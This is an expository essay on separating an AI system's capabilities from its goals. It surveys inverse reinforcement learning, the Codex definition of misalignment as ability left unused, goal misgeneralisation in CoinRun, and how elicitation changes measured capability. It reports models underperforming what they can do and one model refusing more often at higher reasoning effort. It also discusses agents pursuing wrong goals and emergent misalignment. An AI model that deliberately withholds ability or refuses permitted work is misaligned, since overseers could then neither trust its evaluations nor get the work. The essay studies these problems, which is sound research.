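### From possible agents to actual ones

For idealised agents, the weak thesis implies independence by variation. If an agent's predictions (P) and goal (U) are separate, we can change the goal and keep the skill, or improve the predictions and keep the goal, as long as the agent can represent the goal and the goal doesn't concern its own intelligence. No one has designed a separate place for U in trained models, so we can't infer from the thesis whether a developer could change a model's goal without changing its skill, or the reverse.

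Even if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it doesn't follow that we can measure capabilities independently of motivations. Taylor shows that agents with different beliefs and different values can make all the same choices. For example, one walker thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, and assigns a disutility of 6 to getting soaked and 1 to carrying an umbrella. Her expected disutility is 2 without the umbrella and 1 with it, so she takes it. A second walker thinks the chance is 1/2 but minds everything that happens in the rain half as much. His expected disutility is 1.5 without the umbrella and 0.75 with it. Both figures are three-quarters of hers, so he takes his umbrella too, and an observer who saw only their choices could not tell which of them had the better forecast.

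## Whether behaviour can reveal skill and goals separately

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which an observer could not do for the two walkers with umbrellas. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or from recordings of behaviour, and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for the method, which are finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising and training machines from an expert's demonstrations.

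Ng and Russell assumed that the expert behaves optimally, so they fixed its skill in advance and had only its goal to infer. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every action gets a reward of 0, every policy is optimal. Any policy is also optimal under a reward that gives 1 for doing exactly what that policy does and 0 for anything else. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but a reward for copying the expert's every action does that very well. Their analysis excludes this reward only because they let rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the action, which is already an assumption about what an agent can want.

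### Goals chosen to fit

Defining ability as success at the agent's own goal becomes trivial if the reward can be chosen to fit whatever the agent does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function might return 1 for whatever it in fact does, which would make it a perfect maximiser. A brick would count as one in the same way. Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which is also measured relative to a goal, has the same weakness.

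MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by supposing that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse smells cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is:

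0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, and they note that one could add a minus sign to the scores of mice that do worse than chance.

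The twitching creature would still get the maximum score if we could choose its utility function after watching it. An evaluator therefore has to specify beforehand the goal, a class of possible goals, or the things a goal may concern. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds the case of a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it has no better option and its behaviour looks optimal. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero to any system that can't affect the outcome in question, but whether this covers every such stone depends on what "affect" means.

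A score of 0.19 also leaves open why the mouse goes the wrong way one time in five. Suppose getting the cheese is worth V to it and missing the cheese is worth −V. In the model behind the score:

P(towards the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βV))

Here β describes how reliably the mouse picks the better option. Doubling V and halving β gives the same 80 per cent, so a mouse that cares twice as much about the cheese but chooses half as reliably behaves exactly the same. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But it also means that an observer can learn only the product of the mouse's skill and its desire for the cheese from its choices.

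### A planner for every goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent is even roughly rational. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want from what they do, given that people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward R, which contains everything the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors:

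π = p(R)

An observer can see at most the policy π. Every pair of planner and reward that produces π fits the evidence equally well.

Suppose a chess player loses every game because he always chooses the move that leads most surely to defeat. Let R be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. His play fits a perfect planner with the reward −R, which would make him a superb player who wants to lose. It also fits a perfectly perverse planner with the reward R, which would make him a player who wants to win but always picks the move that serves that goal worst. Or his planner may ignore rewards altogether and produce these moves out of habit, in which case he could have any goal or none.

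Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward and always output the observed policy. Behaviour by itself therefore cannot rule out any reward, though it can rule out some combinations of planner and reward. Bad play in a game, for example, rules out a perfect planner with a reward for winning.

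More observation won't help, because in the proof the observer already knows the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Christiano had posed much the same puzzle, the easy goal inference problem. We are given unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and we have to find a reasonable account of what the person wants. He thought that even this problem was wide open.

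The mistake can be serious for a machine that acts on the reward it has inferred. Suppose its available policies have values between −10 and 10 under the reward R, and it picks one with value v. If the person's reward really is R, the machine falls short of the best policy by 10 − v. If it is −R, the machine falls short by 10 + v. At least one of these shortfalls is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy has a worst-case shortfall of at least half the maximum, and that observing the person's behaviour does not help to avoid this.

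### Why the simplest pair is not the intended one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor cannot exclude the perverse chess player, even though he sounds contrived. They measure simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter did. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must together generate the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The planner that ignores its reward comes very close to this minimum, since it is that program plus an instruction to disregard the reward. The reward for doing exactly what the policy does is nearly as short, and its planner only has to pick the action with the highest reward. The perverse version adds only two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, so it is barely longer.

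The pair we want, which describes the person's real wishes and weaknesses, should be longer because it specifies how far each action falls short of what the person wanted, which the policy alone does not.

This last step is the weakest, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove it only by assuming that a person's errors are hard to compute from that person's policy. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by representing what they want and then planning for it imperfectly, in which case the intended pair would be about as short as any. No one has ruled this out. In his introduction to Armstrong's summary of the argument, Rohin Shah also cautions that the proof concerns program length and doesn't clearly extend to other ways of penalising complexity in machine learning.

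The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on that step. However long the intended pair is, its negation is only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to conclude that a player is strong and wants to lose, rather than perverse and wants to win.

### Telling two losing players apart

Hardly anyone who watched the chess player would suspect perverse planning. They would wonder whether he was an ordinary weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose. A list of his results fits both. A record of his moves may help, because weak players make characteristic mistakes, but a strong player can copy them. Some further observations would do better:

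| Observation | Weak player trying to win | Strong player trying to lose | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games against players as weak as he seems | Wins some | Loses all | Honest attempts don't fail systematically |
| A large prize for winning | Goes on losing | Starts to win | He wants the prize more than he wants to lose |
| A new rule that whoever gives checkmate loses | Avoids giving checkmate | Gives checkmate | He cares about the official result, not the checkmate itself |
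| More time for each move | Holds out longer | Loses sooner | He spends the time pursuing his aim |

If there are no draws, a chess player with an even chance against each of 20 weak opponents will lose all 20 games by bad luck about once in a million tries. Losing them all is therefore evidence of more than bad luck, as is a score far below chance on a memory test, but neither result proves that the person meant to fail. A man who wrongly believes that giving checkmate loses the game could plan brilliantly, try hard to win and still lose to every beginner. Changing the rules so that giving checkmate does lose would distinguish him from a player who wants to lose, because he would go on playing as before while the other player would start giving checkmate. The change would reveal less about the other player's skill, since his opponents would now want to be checkmated and would be helping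 him.

If a man who keeps losing at chess is offered a cash prize for winning, a win reveals more about his skill than another loss does. If he starts beating good players, he can evidently play chess, assuming little more than that he didn't learn overnight. If he keeps losing, he may be a weak player, or he may want to lose more than he wants the money.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of these tests. The complete policy already includes what the player would do if someone offered him a prize, and a planner that ignores rewards fits that behaviour too. The tests are still useful because it is easier to believe that the player would like £10,000 than that he has tried to win every game he ever played.

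### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for whatever lets us choose between pairs of skills and goals that produce the same behaviour. They imagine a contestant in a spelling contest who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. We conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. His behaviour would equally fit someone who wanted to get it wrong and look ashamed, but we assume that people feel ashamed when they fail at something they wanted to do. People largely agree in such judgments, which is why they can usually tell whether someone made a mistake or did what they wanted. It is doubtful how far these judgments apply to a language model, which may have learned its apologies from text that people wrote.

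Most work in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose partly at random but are more likely to pick better actions. Christiano thinks this assumption has been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably won't be good enough for designing a city. He calls the model of human error "the main affair". A machine that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate them. To do better, it has to know which of their actions were mistakes.

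Researchers have tried more realistic models. One method, reported by MIT News in 2024, infers from a few past actions how much computation an agent can use to make a decision. Its developers used it to predict players' moves in chess matches. But if an observer assumes that the players want to win, a strong player who loses on purpose will look like one who can do little computation.

A mistaken model of the planner leads to a mistaken inference about the goal. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. An observer who assumes that people carry out their plans will infer that the doughnut was the aim all along. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of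 Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. However, their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which the error in the reward shrank as the model of behaviour improved. A roughly correct model of the planner may therefore be useful, but we can't assume that the goal inferred from it will be close to the true one.

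### What changing the environment can add

If we do know the planner, new environments can narrow down the goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that watching an expert in a single environment can't reveal a reward that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, because such rewards cancel out and never change which action is best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward inferred from several environments will also work in new ones if the original environments differ enough, even though it may not be exactly the true reward.

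These results depend on knowing how the agent plans. The method in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which applies to games between several agents, still needs a similar assumption, that some players are approximately optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) stress in the published version of their paper that observing an agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity they describe.

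One can also assume the goal and infer what the agent knows. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which of them works. Suppose treatment A can cure only patients with the condition, and B only patients without it. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition, α, and finds that the agent switches from B to A when α reaches 0.6. If the agent wants to cure patients, both treatments must look equally good to it at that point. Writing a and b for the cure rates it expects in the right patients:

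0.6 × a = 0.4 × b

We can therefore infer, without asking the agent, that it expects b to be one and a half times a. But an agent that had the same beliefs but wanted patients to stay ill would switch the other way, from A to B, at the same point. If we assumed that it wanted to cure them, we would conclude that it had mixed up the two treatments.

We can infer something about an agent's skill and knowledge from its behaviour if we assume something about its goal, and about its goal if we assume something about its skill. A passive record of behaviour, such as a list of answers or lost games, cannot reveal skill and goals separately without an assumption from elsewhere. Even if we know an agent's goals and surroundings perfectly, its behaviour may not fully determine its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore covers the more modest question of which actions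 an AI might take in a new environment, given the range of beliefs it could hold.

### Looking inside

Some differences that don't show in behaviour may be visible in the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. If Alice were a program, we could read it to see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stayed in when those chances were good or when they were bad.

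That works only if the variable named "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. In a trained network, nobody has labelled the variables. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, tools that read information from a model's internal activity, to look for what an agent represents about its goal and surroundings. Researchers can then judge the agent's actions by its own beliefs. An agent that heads the wrong way because its internal map is wrong may still be pursuing its goal competently. Researchers still have to assume that the model uses the information the probe finds, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its decisions.

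Even a complete and correctly labelled program may not determine what an agent's goal is. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. We could say that it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides this desire, that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes what it wants. All three descriptions fit, even though we know everything about how the agent works. Christiano suspects that a full science of the human mind might similarly show that the question of what a person really wants isn't well defined.

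## Misalignment defined as an ability left unused

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do", though he doubted that what a person really wants is always well defined. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned because it was trying to get what H wanted. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

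This definition lets alignment vary independently of capability, at least above some minimum level of capability. Christiano notes that it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if it can't recognise H. He also calls the definition extremely imprecise, because nobody knows quite what it means for an AI to have a motive. We can't simply infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproductive success, but that isn't what people generally aim for.

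In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah described this approach as dividing the problem of building useful AI into motivation and competence. Researchers had more often divided it into defining the behaviour they wanted and optimising for it. Shah thought a slightly wrong definition could lead to very bad outcomes under strong optimisation, whereas a well-motivated but incompetent system would probably cause only small problems. Like Christiano, he thought the division applied only to systems with some minimum ability, since it makes little sense to ask whether a program that reads handwritten digits is trying to help.

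Other commenters questioned where the line falls. One pointed out that protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs would count as competence, and might therefore wrongly seem less urgent. Another asked about a machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning with bad assumptions about people and infers an entirely wrong reward. We could describe it as trying to do what the user wants but mistaken about what that is, or as pursuing something else. In the apples example, we could test which description fits by telling the assistant that H prefers oranges and seeing what it buys next, but this wouldn't help with a machine that interprets every correction through the same bad assumptions.

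### A definition for language models

Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to make the idea measurable in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write computer programs. Informally, they called a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task we want done but "chooses" not to do it, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. They weren't sure that a language model has intentions, but they thought Codex was more accurately described as trying to continue a text in the manner of its training data than as trying to help the user.

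Under the more precise definition, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing when the user wants A from when the user wants B. Because of the last requirement, a model isn't misaligned for giving the wrong output when it can't tell whether a programming teacher wants working code or an example of a common bug.

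Under this definition, a model can be capable of a task X even if it never does X in ordinary use. Either of two conditions is enough. One is that someone can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on much less data than its pretraining used, altering its internals directly, or using some other technique that draws on abilities the model already has. The other is that the model is capable of a different task Y that we know requires it to do X.

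This definition resembles the conditional analysis of ability, with trying replaced by a prompt or some extra training. It treats any relevant ability that the model leaves unused as a sign of misalignment. But the prompt or training must not add the ability, and we can check that only if we know whether the model already had it. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that the definition has various problems, without listing them.

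### Buggy code in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 short programming problems, each with a description, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 of the problems they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Before each problem, they put three other problems in the prompt with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. In other runs they gave no examples, or told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

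Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues inferred from the gap that Codex was capable of better code. They assumed, without testing, that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction, and concluded that it was misaligned.

The buggy examples may have confused Codex, so that it couldn't write good code after seeing them. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the public code it was trained on is full of ordinary mistakes. The widening gap doesn't show whether they were right. If buggy examples reduced every model's correct answers by a third, a small model might fall from 15 to 10 per cent and a large one from 60 to 40 per cent. The gap would grow from 5 points to 20, even though both models' scores fell by the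 same proportion.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a related experiment in which four models, with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, had to complete partly written programs. The models solved 41.1 to 54.9 per cent of the problems on the first try when the given code was sound, and 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when it contained a potential bug. A model with 16 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

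The models solved only 3.9 to 9.3 per cent of the problems when they had to write the whole program themselves, so most of the drop came from losing a good start that someone else had written, rather than from leaving an ability unused. The paper suggests that the models overlook small changes in code, and that they can't work around a bug because high-quality code seldom contains examples of doing so. If so, much of the failure was a lack of ability.

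Another critic objected that a model trained to imitate text is working as intended when it continues buggy code with more buggy code. Chen and colleagues could agree, because they compare the model's output with what the user wants, not with what training rewarded.

### Measuring unused ability

Later in 2021, Beth Barnes, who had worked on the Codex definition, called for more research of this kind. For example, researchers could put common misconceptions in the prompt of a trivia test and see whether accuracy fell. In a more detailed proposal, human labellers would flag outputs that were clearly worse than the model could have produced.

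Labellers who were wrong about what a model could do would also misjudge its alignment, so researchers would give them a list of its capabilities. Barnes's draft credited the largest models of 2021 with almost perfect English spelling and the ability to ask for clarification, but not with mental arithmetic beyond a few digits. Some of those limits are now long out of date, and a labeller who still used the list would excuse mistakes that a current model could easily avoid.

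One commenter objected to the condition about task Y. If we see only a model's outputs, we can't know that it has to do X to do Y, because it may have another method. For example, a model that gets 347 + 285 right might add in a way that never treats the digits separately, so we can't conclude from its answer that it can add single digits.

Barnes agreed that we need some assumptions about what happens inside the model. But she thought that knowing X only as part of something larger would often be close enough, since a little thought or training might let the model work out X. She was concerned about whether a model could use X in a plan to outsmart us. She added that it might be able to even if no prompt or fine-tuning could get it to output X, much as people use knowledge they can't report. The commenter replied that this doesn't help show misalignment, because doing arithmetic internally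 isn't the same as outputting it, and the definition requires the model to be capable of outputting A.

Users also want several things at once. They may want code that not only works but is short, clear and free of profanity. A model that writes a buggy program is misaligned only if it could have written one that was better overall and could tell how the user would weigh these qualities. Someone replied that the definition tacitly assumes other things are equal, and that A should ideally be the best answer by the user's standards and B any worse answer. They also warned against relying on single cases, since a model that guessed at random what the user wanted would sometimes be right.

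Nobody in the discussion could say exactly how much fine-tuning is too much. One suggestion was to train a model briefly on three-digit sums and see whether it improved at adding single digits. An improvement would show that the model already had the ability, but only if the training was too slight to have taught it. But fine-tuning isn't always slight. Fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex took about as much computation as training the language model it started from, and hardly anyone would say that the original model could already program as well as Codex.

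Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, gives a simpler version in *What is the alignment problem?*. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then due to a lack of capability, a lack of alignment or both. Leike admits that it is very hard to prove that a system could do something it doesn't do. If a customer service representative doesn't answer your question, you can't easily tell whether they don't know the answer or have orders not to give it. An evaluator who is bad at eliciting a model's abilities will therefore tend to mistake misaligned models for incompetent ones.

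Leike's definition also makes alignment depend on capability. Suppose a model can solve at most 60 per cent of a set of problems, and does so. If further training let it solve 80 per cent but it kept solving only 60, it would become misaligned without any change in its answers. Christiano's definition would also require us to ask why the model wasn't using what it had learned.

### The agent that ran past the coin

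*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco's team moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

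In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much less common.

The agent's score alone doesn't show which goal it has. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. This was only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right, and got the coin by running into it. They also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

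To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. This suggests that it was trying to go right, not to reach the coin's old location. However, the system also had a component that estimated future reward during training, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. The component that chose actions and the one that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so what counts as the system's goal depends on which component we look at.

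### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

To say that the agent's capability carried over to the new levels but its goal did not, we need to be able to tell the two apart. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) adapted the Codex definition for this purpose. They call a model capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. Any capability the model exhibits without tuning then counts as a goal consistent with its behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

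By these definitions, a goal is a task the model already does, and an unused capability is a task it would do after a little tuning. The two differ in degree, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. The CoinRun case seems to fit that definition. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that proposed two possible goals and let a person pick the right one. After 100,000 more steps of training towards that goal, their agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The standard agent's original training had taken 200 million steps.

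In one example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask for the missing values before answering. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after being told, it correctly answered 8. It could evidently do the sum, but it behaved as if it had to ask a question first.

Another example is harder to classify. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training it could follow a bot that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties. The agent could clearly still navigate around obstacles. But the designers wanted it to notice the penalties, leave the bot and find the right order by exploring, and its path doesn't show that it could. If it couldn't,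 this was a failure of capability by Shah and colleagues' definition.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test instead. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the agent's path:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R)

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d)

Here R ranges over possible goals, and d ranges over policies without a goal. If the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher, it has misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The test gave a probability of 99.99 per cent that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent, but only about 7 per cent for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed.

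Some reward fits any behaviour, including the stuck policy's, so the result depends on which goals are on the list and how probable each one is initially. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful starting probabilities are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

### Later work on misgeneralised goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can produce a skilled agent without settling its goal. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, with a score between 0 and 1 in each, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce either a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that seeks the corner. *The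 Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for training situations in which two goals call for exactly the same behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that an ideal form of training would avoid the problem. An adversary would keep choosing the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would soon meet mazes where doing so lowered its score. In their experiments, existing approximations to this method made goal misgeneralisation less common but didn't always prevent it.

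An agent's goals may also be partly predictable from its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to seek one object and then, in a second stage of training, a different one. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours or shapes it had never seen. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first target after training on the second.

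Preference is still hard to separate from skill in this experiment. In modeling the agents' choices, Brown and Young treat reaching neither object within 200 steps as a third option that an agent may prefer, but an agent that got lost would produce the same result.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents that earned rewards only for opening chests went out of their way to collect more keys than they could use. The paper points out that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake.

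More capable models can generalise in unintended ways too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, makes it misaligned across many other subjects. A model may also make a mistake that it can explain. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the explanation would then be evidence of misalignment, because it would suggest that the model could tell what its user wanted.

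## How prompting and further training change what a model can do

Under the Codex definition, a model is capable of a task if a new prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task. In 2020, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, and users discovered how much a prompt can matter. In *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, a commenter quoted the writer Gwern Branwen: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Nearly every time GPT-3 had failed him, Branwen eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Another early user, who thought a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work, wrote an essay called *GPT-3* and ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story five times each to show how much the quality could vary.

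### From better prompts to reasoning models

In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. It got 76.2 per cent right when it saw only the passage, and 86.4 per cent when it first saw a few examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made it clear that the answer should be a single word.

In 2022, researchers found that models did better at arithmetic and logic if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. At first the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, but as *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (2023) recounts, a general instruction without examples also helped. When Takeshi Kojima and colleagues used the instruction "Let's think step by step", one GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

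Tools removed a different obstacle, the need for the model to do its own arithmetic. When Luyu Gao and colleagues (2022) had Codex write a short program for each school mathematics problem and let a computer run it, Codex's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 72.0 per cent. Fine-tuning could make a larger difference. After its fine-tuning on code, Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

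After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write long workings without being told to. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model this way. Its single-attempt accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent.

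Zhang and colleagues noticed that the trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". When they forced the untrained model to begin with the same word, and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose to 13.23 per cent, an increase about a third as large as the one from training.

Other recent results also show scores changing a lot without any new knowledge. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a model whose score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by almost half, to 25.14, after further pretraining. The model seemed worse at reasoning because it often gave the right answer and then kept writing. It no longer learned when to stop because of a mistake in the training set-up. Correcting the mistake and training on the same data gave a score of 66.44.

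Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity directly. They measured how a step-by-step prompt changed the activity of a 14-billion-parameter model, converted the difference to fit a related 7-billion-parameter model, and added it to the smaller model's activity as it worked. The smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent without further training. A version that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 18.2 per cent, even with a step-by-step prompt.

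Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the leading models may depend less on wording. But their scores also depend on their settings, as Claude Fable 5 showed when it refused more often at higher reasoning effort.

### The best score within a budget

If a score depends so much on elicitation, one solution is to put the elicitation into the definition. A model's capability on a task is then its best expected score over a stated set of methods within a stated budget:

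capability(M, T | S, B) = max { expected score of model M on task T with method e : e is in S and costs at most B }

Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of a set of questions correctly with a plain prompt, 55 per cent with a step-by-step prompt, and 70 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. If S contains only the two prompts, the model's capability is 55 per cent. If S also includes fine-tuning, and B covers 1,000 examples, the model's capability is 70 per cent. An evaluator who has tried only some of the methods in S has found a lower bound on the model's capability.

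Other researchers also define capability relative to a method, but don't take the maximum. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Balasubramanian and colleagues average performance over a range of prompts and require that it hold up when the wording changes slightly. An average is useful to a customer, who will write ordinary prompts, while someone worried about what a determined attacker could get out of the model needs the maximum. This difference is similar to Cronbach's distinction between typical and maximum performance.

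When a developer says that a model cannot do something but doesn't state the methods or the budget, we can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer didn't try hard enough. With an unlimited budget, the claim would nearly always be false, because a language model normally gives every possible piece of text some probability and so would eventually write any finite text, including a correct proof or a working program. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking words at random would eventually produce the right reasoning.

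The set of methods needs limits as well. If a prompt could contain the answers, any model that reads prompts competently would get full marks. The evaluator also has to choose the best method using one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise, an evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts will pick one that did well partly by luck.

This definition makes capability independent of motivation because it doesn't refer to what the model is trying to do. But a method can raise a score either by changing what the model tries to do or by making its attempts more successful, and the maximum score doesn't show which happened.

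### A right answer in 256 attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2 per cent of attempts. The probability that it solves it at least once in 256 independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^256 ≈ 0.994

The model's expected score on the problem is 2 per cent with one attempt, and about 99.4 per cent with 256 attempts and a perfect way to recognise a right answer. Neither figure is the true one, because the relevant one depends on how the model is used. A hacker looking for a way into a computer system can fail 255 times if the failures have no consequences, but a patient could be harmed by the first wrong dose of a drug.

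If nobody can recognise the right answer, the extra attempts may be useless. About five of the 256 answers will be right, so picking one at random still gives a 2 per cent chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer may help, but not if the model makes the same mistake in 10 per cent of its attempts, because that wrong answer will appear about 26 times.

An imperfect checker gives a result in between. If it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about five right answers and 12 or 13 wrong ones will pass. A random choice among those is right about 29 per cent of the time. The 99.4 per cent is therefore a result for the model and a perfect checker together. Similarly, a thief who doesn't know a lock's combination can open it by trying all 1,000 possibilities, because the lock opens at the right one.

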